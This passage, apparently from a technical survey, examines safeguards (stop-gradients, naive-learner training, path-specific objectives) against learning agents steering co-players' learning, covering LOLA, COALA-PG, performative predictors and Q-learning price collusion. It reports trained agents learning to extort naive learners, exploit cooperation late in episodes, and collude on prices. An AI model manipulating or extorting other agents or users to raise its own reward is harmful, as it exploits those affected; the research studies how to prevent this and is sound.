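Farquhar and colleagues define the incentive precisely enough to check for it. They use causal influence diagrams, in which nodes stand for the agent's decisions, its rewards and other parts of the world, and arrows show direct causal influence. An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable $X$ if it could change its expected return by setting $X$ separately from its other effects. Formally, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$ there is some action $a$ for which

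$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U_{X_a}\mid \mathrm{pa}^A\,]\neq\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U\mid \mathrm{pa}^A\,].$$

Here $U$ is the total return, $\mathrm{pa}^A$ is what the agent observes before it decides, and $U_{X_a}$ is the return if the agent followed its policy but $X$ took the value it would have had after action $a$.

Under the simpler graphical test, a diagram with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive over $X$ if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through $X$ to a reward. The path shows that an incentive is possible, but whether a particular agent has one depends on the probabilities and rewards assigned to the diagram.

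Farquhar and colleagues apply the test to users' preferences and do not discuss a co-player's parameters, so this analysis extends their work. Let $A$ be the agent's policy in the current match, $R_1$ its reward in that match, $Z$ the co-player's parameters after its next update, and $R_2$ the agent's reward in the next match. An arrow runs from $A$ to $Z$ because the co-player learns from the current match, and another runs from $Z$ to $R_2$ because the co-player's new parameters affect the next match.

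If training counts both rewards, the path $A\to Z\to R_2$ can give the agent an incentive to steer the co-player's learning. Naive-learner training counts only $R_1$, so no path leads from $Z$ to a counted reward, and the incentive disappears. The arrow from $A$ to $Z$ remains, so any given policy influences the co-player exactly as much as before.

Measure (a) applies to a different diagram, in which a LOLA agent's objective contains a predicted version of $Z$. The stop-gradient cuts only the arrow from the agent's policy to that prediction. Measure (c) removes information that the agent could use in later decisions but leaves the path $A\to Z\to R_2$ intact, so the diagram still admits the incentive under lifetime return.

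### Scoring an action against a default

Ending the count at the co-player's next update is a blunt way to break the path, because it also removes any reason to plan for later matches. Farquhar and colleagues propose a path-specific objective, which keeps later rewards but blocks the route through the delicate state. It gives an action $a$ the score

$$U_{\pi,\;Z_{\bar a},\;a},$$

where $\bar a$ is a default action, $Z_{\bar a}$ is the value that the delicate state would have had if the agent had taken the default, and $\pi$ is the policy that the agent expects to follow afterwards. With a co-player's parameters as the delicate state, the score answers the following question: how well would this action do if the co-player had learned from the default action instead?

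Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1. A short path gives 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push the person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10. The path-specific objective scores the short path as if the person were still there, so that path earns nothing and the agent takes the long one. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short path, because it can still respond to the delicate state (the person's position) without using it as a means to an end.

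A developer has to estimate $Z_{\bar a}$. The most principled way is to simulate the delicate state under a trustworthy default policy. Farquhar and colleagues also allow approximating it with a rule for how the state tends to change, or with the state's current value. Using the current value means holding $\theta^2$ fixed, as a naive learner does.

A stop-gradient on a predicted learning step, as in LookAhead, corresponds to holding the co-player at an unusual default, the value that results from the agent's current policy. This default changes as the agent's policy changes, so over many updates the agent keeps adjusting to learning that its earlier behaviour caused. In a path-specific objective, the default must not depend on the action under evaluation. Farquhar and colleagues add that it should not depend on the agent's current policy either, or the standard convergence results for the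 training algorithm no longer apply.

The path-specific objective is also much harder to compute. Path-specific effects that take more than one time step generally cannot be identified from experiments. The developer needs the reward in a history where the agent took one action and the co-player learned from another, and no ordinary trial produces that history. Farquhar and colleagues note that simulation can provide this reward under further assumptions. If the co-player is software, a developer could train a copy of it against the default policy and then substitute the copy in the agent's next match. A developer cannot copy a human co-player, and would also have trouble observing the beliefs or habits that make up the delicate state.

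### Removing the incentive but not the influence

Farquhar and colleagues do not try to keep the delicate state constant, so the safety of their method depends on the stability condition, which requires side effects to be mostly harmless.

This condition can fail badly when the agent is a naive defector. Suppose an agent chooses one policy for two long matches of the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In the first match, the co-player cooperates half the time regardless of what the agent does. Between matches, the co-player learns the fixed rate of cooperation that gives it the highest payoff against the agent's policy. If the agent always defects, the co-player learns never to cooperate. If the agent plays tit-for-tat, the co-player learns always to cooperate. It also learns always to cooperate against an extortion policy that cooperates with probabilities 11/13, 1/2, 7/26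 and 0 after the four joint outcomes. The extortion policy gives the agent three times as large a gain over mutual defection as the co-player gets.

Each total in the table is the sum of the average scores per round from the two matches. The three middle rows show what the agent's total would be if the objective replaced the co-player's actual learning with a fixed value.

| | Always defect | Tit-for-tat | Extortion |
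|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's actual total | 4.00 | 5.25 | 6.29 |
| Co-player held at its starting policy | 6.00 | 4.50 | 5.13 |
| Co-player set as if the agent had played tit-for-tat | 8.00 | 5.25 | 6.29 |
| Co-player set as if the agent had always defected | 4.00 | 3.25 | 3.56 |
| Co-player's actual total | 1.50 | 5.25 | 3.43 |

Training on the actual total selects extortion, which the safeguard is meant to prevent. All three blocked objectives select constant defection. The agent then scores over two points less than it would with extortion, and the co-player gets less than half of what it would get against an extorter. The agent has no incentive to teach its co-player to defect and would score higher if the co-player kept cooperating, but its play still teaches the co-player to defect.

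A cooperative default does not help. With tit-for-tat as the default, the objective assumes a fully cooperative co-player in the second match and scores defection at 8, which the agent can never get by defecting. The result depends on where the co-player starts. If the co-player already played tit-for-tat in the first match, an objective that held it to that strategy would score constant defection at about 2 and tit-for-tat at 6, because the co-player would retaliate within each match.

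Farquhar and colleagues expect stability in systems that are easy to isolate, such as the code that computes a reward, and in systems that already withstand pressure from many sides, such as people's political preferences. Another learning algorithm fits neither description, because its parameters change in response to whatever it encounters, whether or not anyone intended them to. Farquhar and colleagues also say that one harmful example is enough to prove a system unstable, whereas stability is hard to prove. By that standard, the example of the naive defector shows that simple learners in the prisoner's dilemma are unstable, but not that every co-player in every game is.

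Farquhar and colleagues' own experiment shows a milder version of the problem. They simulated a population of recommender systems in which users grew more interested in whatever they were shown and the best systems regularly replaced the worst. When they scored the systems as if users' tastes had not changed, tastes drifted more slowly, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Tastes still drifted, though, because an accurate recommender shows people more of what they already like. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

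### Predictors that make their own forecasts true

The best mathematical result on how a stop-gradient affects an influential system concerns predictors. A published forecast can change the event it describes, as when a warning about a bank leads customers to withdraw their money. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* (Treutlein and Hudson, January 2023) studied this case. The result later became an appendix to *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023).

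Let $p$ be the forecast probability of an event and $f(p)$ its true probability once the forecast is public. A forecast is self-consistent, or a fixed point, if $f(p)=p$. Developers score the predictor with a strictly proper scoring rule, under which the uniquely best report for an event with a given probability is that probability. The negative squared error is one such rule. With that rule, the gradient of the expected score is

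$$\underbrace{2\,(f(p)-p)}_{\text{accuracy}}\;-\;\underbrace{f'(p)\,(1-2p)}_{\text{influence}}.$$

The accuracy part moves the forecast towards the truth, while the influence part moves it towards values that make the event easier to predict. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general version of this split for differentiable proper scoring rules. A stop-gradient on $f(p)$ removes the influence part and leaves the accuracy part, which is zero exactly where the forecast is self-consistent.

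In one example, forecasting that a concert will sell out prompts more people to buy tickets, so a forecast of $p$ makes the true probability of a sell-out $f(p)=0.3+0.5p$. The only self-consistent forecast is 0.6. A stop-gradient predictor that starts at 0.5 faces a true probability of 0.55, so it raises its forecast, and it continues until it reaches 0.6. A predictor that also optimises the forecast's effect on the outcome reports 1. This forecast is less accurate, since the true probability is only 0.8, but its expected squared error is 0.20, compared with 0.24 for a forecast of 0.6, because the outcome is more certain.

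The convergence result is local and requires the response $f$ to be continuously differentiable with a slope below 1 at the fixed point, so that a small rise in the forecast raises the true probability by less. It also requires small learning steps and a strictly proper scoring rule that is sufficiently smooth and curved at that point. Treutlein and Hudson also prove that the procedure is the same as naive learning in a two-player game where the predictor chooses $p$ and the other player always answers with $f(p)$.

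Incentives to misreport can distort predictions considerably. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 random response functions for events with five possible outcomes. The reports that maximised the expected squared-error score were an average straight-line distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities, whereas a stop-gradient predictor that converges reports the true probabilities.

A self-consistent forecast can still do harm, because accuracy is no guide to whether the predicted event is a good one. In Oesterheld and colleagues' bank example, the chance of a run after a forecast of $p$ is

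$$f(p)=p-\tfrac{3}{2}(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9).$$

The fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. At 0.6 the slope is above 1, so small errors grow. With small steps, a stop-gradient predictor that starts at 0.5 ends at 0.1, while one that starts at 0.7 ends at 0.9. Both final forecasts are correct, but the 0.9 forecast helps make a bank run probable. The predictor has no incentive to choose or avoid that outcome.

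Treutlein and Hudson still prefer a stop-gradient predictor to one that optimises its influence, because the stop-gradient predictor reports what it believes and does not select among the fixed points to serve a goal. They consider it safer still to ask only for predictions about things the predictor cannot affect. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) studies a related way to remove the influence itself. It conditions the forecast on other variables that separate the forecast from the outcome, so that the probability to be predicted no longer depends on the forecast. The paper proves that even then the usual proper scoring rules fail to elicit correct forecasts, so developers need other methods.

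A predictor can also lack the incentive because it has little influence. Treutlein and Hudson model a market whose forecast is a weighted average of the traders' reports. If every trader has little weight and $f$ is smooth enough, the market's equilibrium forecast is close to a fixed point without any stop-gradient. Each trader ignores its own negligible influence, but their combined forecast can still cause a bank run.

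The result for predictors depends on how the training computes its gradient. The predictor makes a forecast, the outcome occurs, and the software differentiates the score while holding that outcome constant. If developers instead use a policy-gradient method, which tries different forecasts and reinforces those that score well, each score includes the forecast's effect on the outcome. Treutlein and Hudson show that training then again favours the forecast that maximises the expected score. A search over training settings that compares accumulated scores can have the same effect. Game-playing agents usually learn by policy gradients, so their training reinforces any influence on a co-player that increases their own reward before the episode ends.

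## Repeated-game experiments with and without the shaping term

The iterated prisoner's dilemma is convenient for testing the safeguard because researchers can train the same agents with and without the shaping term and attribute any difference in outcome to that term.

### Naive learners and LOLA agents

Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of agents with memory-one policies, using payoffs of 0, -1, -2 and -3 and a discount factor of 0.96 per round. Their version of LOLA has no anticipation term, so the shaping term is the only difference between their LOLA agents and their naive learners. The agents either computed exact gradients or estimated them from sampled play. Each score below is the average reward per round at the end of training, across 50 runs. Mutual cooperation gives -1 and mutual defection gives -2.

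| Pair | Gradients | Average reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two naive learners | exact | -1.98 | 0.14 |
| Two LOLA agents | exact | -1.06 | 0.19 |
| Two naive learners | sampled | -1.98 | 0.00 |
| Two LOLA agents | sampled | -1.17 | 0.34 |

With exact gradients, Foerster and colleagues also reported an 81% probability of tit-for-tat play for LOLA agents and 21% for naive learners. The rewards are a safer guide than these percentages. The 21% can hardly be a share of runs, since the average reward would be about -1.8 if a fifth of the naive pairs had cooperated.

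In a separate experiment, a LOLA agent played against a naive learner. The LOLA agent averaged -1.28 points a round and the naive learner -1.54, while two naive learners averaged -1.99 each and two LOLA agents -1.04 each. An agent therefore does better with the shaping term against either type of co-player. If only one developer removed the term, its agent would score 0.71 points a round lower against a naive learner and 0.50 lower against a LOLA agent.

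The naive learner also benefits from being shaped. It scores 0.45 points more against a LOLA agent than against another naive learner, although the LOLA agent gains more. A safeguard that stops the shaping therefore lowers the score of the co-player it is meant to protect.

To test whether this would start an arms race, Foerster and colleagues built an agent that assumes its co-player is a LOLA agent and shapes it on that basis. Against a LOLA agent it scored -1.17, worse than the -1.04 that an ordinary LOLA agent gets, so the extra sophistication did not help. They left open whether an adversary could exploit LOLA with a global search instead of gradients.

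The shaping term also affects policies with more than five parameters. LOLA agents and naive learners differed in the same way over ten training runs in the Coin Game, where recurrent neural networks control the agents and cooperating means leaving the other agent's coins alone over many moves.

In matching pennies with exact gradients, LOLA agents reached the equilibrium in 98.8% of cases and naive learners never did. The shaping and anticipation terms are equal in a two-player zero-sum game, so LOLA without anticipation is the same algorithm as LookAhead. An agent with the stop-gradient, measure (a), would therefore have learned just as well, so the result is not evidence against that measure. An agent trained as a naive learner, measure (b), would have failed.

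### LOLA with a stop-gradient

Letcher and colleagues ran the closest test of measure (a). Their LOLA agents follow all three terms, so LookAhead differs from LOLA only in the stop-gradient. They did 300 training runs of the iterated prisoner's dilemma with a learning rate of 1 and, again, a discount factor of 0.96. Each run started from random policies centred on a 50% chance of cooperating. They tested naive learners, LookAhead, LOLA and SOS, as well as Consensus Optimisation and Symplectic Gradient Adjustment, two methods that adjust gradients to help learning converge but are not designed to shape other learners.

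LOLA and SOS agents mostly learned tit-for-tat and ended with losses close to 1, the value for full cooperation. The other four methods, including LookAhead, mostly ended in defection. LookAhead's losses were clearly higher than LOLA's, but Letcher and colleagues show them only as a curve, so the size of this gap is known less precisely than that of the gap between naive learners and LOLA agents.

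Anticipation alone does not help, as a small calculation shows. When the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0 and both agents cooperate half the time whatever has happened before, the co-player's next naive step lowers its chance of cooperating by the same amount after each of the four outcomes. Agent 1 therefore predicts a co-player that is slightly less cooperative but still does not react to anything agent 1 does. Defection gives agent 1 a higher payoff against such a co-player, so the LookAhead gradient points towards defection, as the naive gradient does.

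The shaping term depends on how agent 1 could change the co-player's learning step. Suppose agent 1 cooperates half the time overall, but its probability of cooperating is $r$ higher after the co-player cooperates than after it defects. Cooperating now lowers the co-player's expected score by 1.5 points in the current round and raises it by $3.5r$ in the next. If we ignore discounting, the co-player's gradient favours cooperation when $r$ exceeds 3/7, or about 0.43. The shaping term pushes agent 1 to increase $r$, and the stop-gradient removes that push.

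### Extortion

The signal that teaches reciprocity can also teach extortion. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that a player can enforce a linear relation between the two players' scores regardless of what the co-player does. With an extortion factor of $\chi$, the extorter's gain over mutual defection is always $\chi$ times the co-player's. For payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the long-run average scores satisfy

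$$s_X-1=\chi\,(s_Y-1),$$

where $X$ is the extorter and $Y$ the co-player.

To build such a strategy, let $c$ be 1 if the extorter cooperated in the last round and 0 if it defected, and let $S_X$ and $S_Y$ be the payoffs from that round. The extorter then cooperates with probability

$$p=c+\phi\,\big[(S_X-1)-\chi\,(S_Y-1)\big],$$

where $\phi$ is a positive constant small enough to keep every $p$ between 0 and 1. With $\chi=3$, the bracket is -4 after mutual cooperation, -13 after only the co-player defected, 7 after only the extorter defected, and 0 after mutual defection. Setting $\phi=1/26$ gives cooperation probabilities of 11/13, 1/2, 7/26 and 0.

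The relation holds because the extorter's rate of cooperation over a long match is the same if the count starts one round later. The change in its chance of cooperating from one round to the next, which equals $\phi$ times the bracket, must therefore average zero. So the average of $S_X-1$ must be three times the average of $S_Y-1$.

If the co-player always cooperates, each round ends either with both cooperating or with the extorter alone defecting. The extorter defects with probability 2/13 after cooperating and cooperates with probability 7/26 after defecting, so in the long run it cooperates in 7/11 of the rounds. The co-player earns $3\times 7/11=21/11$, or about 1.91 a round, and the extorter earns $3\times 7/11+5\times 4/11=41/11$, or about 3.73. The Aperiodical, a mathematics site, reports jail terms of about 3.1 years for the cooperator and 1.3 for the extorter in its account of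 Press and Dyson's paper, which match these scores subtracted from 5.

The same strategy gives the following long-run scores against other co-players.

| Co-player | Extorter's score | Co-player's score |
|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cooperates half the time | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always cooperates | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| Plays tit-for-tat | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Plays the same extortion strategy | 1.00 | 1.00 |

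A learner that adjusts its play to raise its own score will cooperate more and more, although the extorter takes three quarters of the joint gain. The learner's best reply is to always cooperate, which according to *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) gives the extorter a higher score than mutual cooperation would. A tit-for-tat player can hold the extorter to a score of 1, but only by accepting the same score itself.

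*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) concludes that extortion has much better evolutionary prospects when the two players come from distinct populations. Systems from different companies, or a system and its human users, are probably closer to that case than copies of one system are.

### How extortion turns into cooperation

In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) use extortion to explain why learning-aware agents cooperate. They began with memory-one agents, exact gradients and payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and -1, each 2 higher than Foerster and colleagues' payoffs. Their learning-aware agents maximise total reward over a series of the co-player's naive learning steps and differentiate through the whole series.

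These agents learned to extort naive learners, even when the agents started out always defecting. Meulemans and colleagues fitted Press and Dyson's formula to 64 of the trained policies and found a close match, but found none for random policies.

They then let two of the trained extorters learn against each other, and both became cooperative, even though two extorters score only 1 each in the table above. An extorter fixes the ratio of the two players' gains but not their size. Any round other than mutual defection pays the two players 5 or 6 points in total instead of 2, so an agent facing an extorter can raise its own score by making such rounds more common. Each extorter therefore has a reason to cooperate more even if it learns naively, and as both do so, neither keeps its larger share. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*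 (2012) reports something similar for evolving populations, in which extortion strategies are not stable and give way to less coercive ones.

In their third experiment, Meulemans and colleagues trained learning-aware agents against both naive learners and each other. Playing naive learners moved the agents from mutual defection towards extortion, while playing each other moved them from extortion towards fairness. Across 32 random seeds, these mixed populations reached robust cooperation, but populations of only learning-aware agents remained in mutual defection.

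That last comparison is close to a test of measure (b). When two of these learning-aware agents meet, each follows its ordinary gradient against the other's current policy. Removing the naive learners from the population therefore removes the shaping signal entirely, and the remaining "learning-aware" agents are effectively naive learners.

Mutual defection is not an equilibrium in the mixed population. For an agent that always defects, the gradient is zero for every parameter except the chance of cooperating after it has defected and the co-player has cooperated. Raising that chance rewards naive learners for cooperating. Agents that began with about a 1% chance of cooperating escaped mutual defection this way, first learning to shape naive learners and later to cooperate with each other. Tit-for-tat isn't an equilibrium there either. Agents that started with it drifted to policies that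 shape naive learners faster, though they still cooperated fully among themselves.

The same account explains when LOLA works. A LOLA agent simulates a naive learner that starts from the co-player's current policy and takes one or more learning steps. After only a few steps, the simulated learner still resembles the real co-player, which is itself a shaper, and both pressures are present. As the steps increase, it moves further from the real co-player, until only the pressure to extort remains. Meulemans and colleagues varied the number of steps from 1 to 20 and found that cooperation broke down as the number grew.

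To test whether the agents were extorting and not simply defecting, a policy trained with 20 steps was frozen and matched against a new naive learner, which cooperated on unfair terms. Adding some of the naive gradient back to the update improved the scores of agents that looked many steps ahead. More shaping therefore does not always improve cooperation, and some of the naive gradient has to remain alongside it.

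### COALA-PG

These results depend on exact gradients and known co-player parameters. Meulemans and colleagues developed COALA-PG (co-agent learning-aware policy gradients) to avoid both requirements. Like other methods that train on lifetime return, it does not need a derivative of the co-player's learning, so a stop-gradient would have nothing to block. The agent sees a long history spanning many episodes.

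The difficulty is that a naive learner usually updates on a batch of $B$ games at once. One action in one game then has only a small effect on the update, of order $1/B$, but the update changes the co-player's behaviour in all $B$ games. COALA-PG therefore gives an action the credit

$$\frac{1}{B}\,G_{\text{now}}+\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}G^{\,b}_{\text{later}},$$

where $G_{\text{now}}$ is the reward in the rest of the current episode of the agent's own game, and $G^{\,b}_{\text{later}}$ is the reward from all later episodes of game $b$. It then sums the resulting gradients over the batch, because averaging them would make the shaping signal vanish when batches are large. Naive-learner training keeps only $G_{\text{now}}$.

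In the main test of COALA-PG, agents played 20 episodes of 10 rounds each in batches of 16 games. Three quarters of their co-players were naive learners and the rest were other COALA-PG agents, but agents were not told which kind they faced. The agents extorted the naive learners and cooperated with each other. Agents trained only against naive learners first steered them into cooperating, then exploited that cooperation towards the end of the 20 episodes. The safeguard is meant to prevent this kind of behaviour.

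Two ablations changed only how actions are credited for rewards. One follows the M-FOS rule and counts the current episode in full instead of dividing it by 16, so later episodes carry relatively little weight. The other credits an action for later rewards in its own game but not for its effect on the other 15. In both cases the whole group ended up defecting. The M-FOS ablation somewhat resembles a partial application of measure (b), since it keeps the shaping signal but lets the immediate reward outweigh it. M-FOS had produced cooperation in its developers' experiments, but those used simple policies and exact returns for each episode. When Meulemans and colleagues removed the naive learners from the population, the COALA-PG agents also stopped cooperating, as the earlier analysis predicted.

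The tests were repeated in CleanUp-lite, a two-player game on a small grid with a polluted river and an orchard. Apples are worth a point each and grow faster when the river is clean, but an agent that spends its time cleaning leaves the apples to the other. Agents can also "zap" each other, which freezes the target for five time steps. COALA-PG agents got naive learners to zap less and clean more. These naive learners were exploited, yet they still earned more than naive learners whose co-players had trained with the other methods. When paired with each other, COALA-PG agents shared the cleaning more fairly than pairs trained with the other methods.

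### What this means for the safeguard

If Meulemans and colleagues are right, the safeguard would remove the incentive to shape other learners, which also produces cooperation, and a co-player that can resist makes the result fair.

If only some developers adopted measure (b), their agents would be naive learners, and agents that kept the shaping signal would extort them. The naive learners' presence would also help the unrestricted agents learn to cooperate with one another, so the precaution would disadvantage the developers who took it and largely benefit the others.

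Only two games directly support the explanation, and it was designed to explain one of them. It also doesn't show that shaping is necessary for cooperation, since naive learners sometimes cooperate without it and in-context learning can produce cooperation too.

### Transparent agents and the game of chicken

The prisoner's dilemma makes shaping look better than it is, because both players want the same escape from mutual defection. In *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, Adrian Hutter compared the prisoner's dilemma with chicken, where each driver wants the other to swerve. His agents play single rounds, but each can predict how the other will act against it and respond to that prediction. An agent must act without predicting at least one time in a thousand, so that the chain of mutual predictions ends. Each run has 1,000 rounds, the agents update after every round,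 and each setting is run 100 times.

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate (swerve) | 30, 30 | 30, 30 |
| One defects (goes straight), the other cooperates | 40, 0 | 40, 0 |
| Both defect | 10, 10 | -30, -30 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the results resembled those in the iterated game. Naive learners always defected. LOLA agents almost always cooperated when their look-ahead rate was about three times the co-player's true learning rate, but did so less reliably when that look-ahead rate was much higher.

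Another of Hutter's experiments bears on a compromise in which a developer trains agents with the shaping term until they cooperate and then switches it off. He started pairs of agents close to a reciprocal policy, with a 95% chance of cooperating in response to predicted cooperation and a 5% chance in response to predicted defection. LOLA agents kept cooperating for all 1,000 updates, but cooperation between naive learners began to decay after a few hundred. Against a co-player that almost always reciprocates, unconditional cooperation scores slightly higher than reciprocity because it avoids occasional accidental retaliation. Naive learners therefore drift towards unconditional cooperation, and each then has less reason to reward the other's cooperation. The compromise might still work for agents that stop learning once deployed.

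In chicken, two naive learners settled into a stable outcome in which one always went straight and the other always swerved. Small differences in their starting policies determined which one swerved, and each averaged 20 points across runs. Two LOLA agents with equal, moderate look-ahead rates did better, and most often both swerved. SOS agents did no better than naive learners.

When two LOLA agents had different look-ahead rates, one could score far more than the other. An agent with a rate of 3 averaged 33.0 points against one with a rate of 1, which averaged 9.8. A higher rate did not always help, since an agent with a rate of 10 scored nothing against one with a rate of 1. Within statistical error, a rate of 3 was a best reply to each of the four rates Hutter tried, so each developer would have a reason to choose it. When both agents used a rate of 3, they averaged about 21 points, hardly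 more than two naive learners.

The worst outcome was a crash, in which both agents went straight and lost 30 points each. Both LOLA and SOS agents could crash this way when Hutter combined high look-ahead rates with the first-order approximations in which the two methods were originally published.

The reason is easiest to see in a plain round of chicken without mutual prediction. If the co-player swerves with probability $y$, an agent's expected score changes at the rate $30-40y$ as it raises its own chance of swerving. At $y=0$ this rate is positive, so a naive learner would start to swerve. An agent that looks ahead also accounts for the co-player having the same incentive to swerve. If it predicts that $y$ will rise above 3/4, its gradient becomes negative and it keeps going straight. Both agents make this prediction, so both keep going straight.

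Hutter attributes the failure of SOS to anticipation, because SOS limits shaping only when shaping opposes the LookAhead gradient, and in this case that gradient can point the wrong way. Measure (a), the stop-gradient, keeps the anticipation term, so it might not prevent such crashes, although Hutter did not test LookAhead on its own. Measure (b) removes the term, and Hutter's naive learners did not crash.

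These results stem from a problem of equilibrium selection. Chicken has two equilibria in which one driver swerves, and each player prefers the one where the other swerves. Shaping lets each agent push for its preferred equilibrium but doesn't help them agree on one. Hutter considers it an open problem to find learning methods that guarantee acceptable outcomes in such games.

### From small games to deployed systems

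When LOLA agents cooperate and otherwise identical LookAhead agents defect, the shaping term must be the cause. These experiments are a less reliable guide to the size of the effect, which depends on the payoffs, look-ahead rates and starting policies that the researchers chose.

A deployed system would also have much less opportunity to shape other learners. In the COALA-PG experiments, an agent met the same co-player for between 5 and 100 consecutive episodes, depending on the test, and naive co-players updated after each episode. Foerster and colleagues mention a more realistic arrangement, in which a company periodically retrains its self-driving cars on data from the whole fleet. One outside agent's behaviour would be a tiny part of that data, so by the $1/B$ argument the agent would have only a weak incentive to steer the next update. Thousands of copies of one agent, all following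 the same policy, could have much more influence.

Researchers can also recognise extortion in these games because they know everyone's payoffs and can compare the gains. Outside experiments, a developer may not know which game the agents are playing. Hutter's two games differ only in the payoff for mutual defection. When it was 10, naive learners always ended up defecting against each other, and shaping usually prevented this. When it was -30, mutual defection was the worst outcome, and naive learners avoided it without shaping, but some of the learning-aware agents did not.

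## Simulations and market data on cooperation between naive learners

Naive learners don't always end in mutual defection, so the safeguard doesn't always prevent agents from cooperating. Economists have found that in simulated markets, pricing programs that take no account of each other's learning regularly end up keeping prices high together, which is cooperation from the sellers' point of view.

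### Q-learning sellers

Most of these programs use Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of estimates. The entry $Q(s,a)$ estimates the total discounted reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and choosing the best-looking action from then on. After each move, the agent adjusts one entry:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right],$$

where $r$ is the reward it has just received, $s'$ the new situation, $\gamma$ the discount factor and $\alpha$ the learning rate. The agent usually takes the action with the highest entry but sometimes explores by picking one at random.

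A Q-learner is a naive learner because its update rule treats the co-player as a fixed part of the environment. The rule also gives little weight to rewards from slowly influencing the co-player's learning. With a discount factor of 0.95, a reward 100 periods away counts for less than 1% as much as an immediate one, while the co-player may take hundreds of thousands of periods to learn.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) used that discount factor in a market with two sellers. Each period, both sellers choose one of 15 prices, from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. Each seller's memory holds only the two prices from the previous period, so its table has 225 situations and 3,375 entries. The chance of exploring in period $t$ is $e^{-\beta t}$, so the sellers choose at random at first and explore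 less over time. A session ends when neither seller's strategy has changed for 100,000 periods.

The outcome measure is the share of the possible gain from collusion that the sellers capture:

$$\Delta=\frac{\bar\pi-\pi^N}{\pi^M-\pi^N},$$

where $\bar\pi$ is a seller's average profit after learning, $\pi^N$ its profit under competition and $\pi^M$ its profit under full collusion. Across 10,000 combinations of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, $\Delta$ averaged between 70% and 90%.

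High prices alone don't prove that sellers are cooperating. Calvano and colleagues point to earlier simulations by Waltman and Kaymak, in which sellers restricted output most when they had neither memory nor foresight. Such sellers could not deter each other, so they had probably failed to learn the best strategy.

Calvano and colleagues forced one trained seller to cut its price for a single period. Costs were 1, and the competitive price was about 1.47. When both sellers had settled at 1.78, the other seller responded to a cut by lowering its own price to about 1.54. Prices usually returned to their old level after five to seven periods. The cut lowered the first seller's discounted profit in more than 95% of cases. Each seller had learned that undercutting was unprofitable given the rival's current behavior. The retaliation also affects what the rival learns, although no part of the training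 rewarded a seller for influencing the other's learning.

Collusion depended on memory and patience. Sellers without memory earned only slightly more than the coarse price grid alone would give them. Lowering the discount factor to 0.35 reduced $\Delta$ to 16%, and rounding prices up to the grid could account for about 12 points of that. Adding sellers weakened collusion but did not end it, with $\Delta$ at 64% for three sellers and 56% for four.

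The main objection is that the sellers learn slowly. At the midpoint of the parameter grid, learning took 850,000 periods on average, or about 97 years if they change prices hourly. Prices start to rise much earlier, but strategies settle only once exploration has nearly stopped, because it is hard to learn from a rival that is still experimenting. Calvano and colleagues also leave open whether a cleverer opponent could exploit the sellers during this period. The extortion results of Meulemans and colleagues, which are for naive learners that follow gradients, suggest that it could, at least if they also apply to Q-learners.

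### Q-learners in the prisoner's dilemma

The pricing results come from simulation alone. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved that Q-learners can move from constant defection to cooperation. Their players remember one round and explore with a fixed probability $\epsilon$. The route passes through three strategies:

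| Strategy | After mutual defection | After mutual cooperation | After only one defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | defect | defect | defect |
| Lose-shift | cooperate | defect | defect |
| Pavlov | cooperate | cooperate | defect |

Suppose the payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the discount factor is 0.6 and nobody explores. Constant mutual defection is then worth $1/(1-0.6)=2.5$ and constant mutual cooperation 7.5. Let the table start with these entries, which favour defection everywhere:

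| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| After mutual defection | 3.5 | 4 |
| After mutual cooperation | 6 | 6.5 |

Both players defect, and the entry for defecting after mutual defection falls from 4 towards 2.5. Once it drops below 3.5, both players cooperate. They still prefer to defect after mutual cooperation, so they alternate between the two outcomes, and the entry for that defection falls from 6.5 towards 4.375. Once it drops below 6, they cooperate after mutual cooperation too and find that this is worth 7.5. From then on they play Pavlov and cooperate in every round.

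For this to happen, the starting entries must be "optimistic" enough, meaning that they overestimate the value of actions the players have not yet tried. In this example, the entry for cooperating after mutual defection must lie between 2.5 and 4.375, and the entry for cooperating after mutual cooperation between 4.375 and 7.5. In Bertrand and colleagues' simulations, the players failed to reach Pavlov when the starting values violated any of the required conditions.

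Payoffs matter too. A player that defects once against Pavlov gains the difference between exploiting a cooperator and mutual cooperation. In the next round both players defect, and after that they cooperate again. Without exploration, Pavlov is therefore stable only if

$$\gamma>\frac{r_{DC}-r_{CC}}{r_{CC}-r_{DD}},$$

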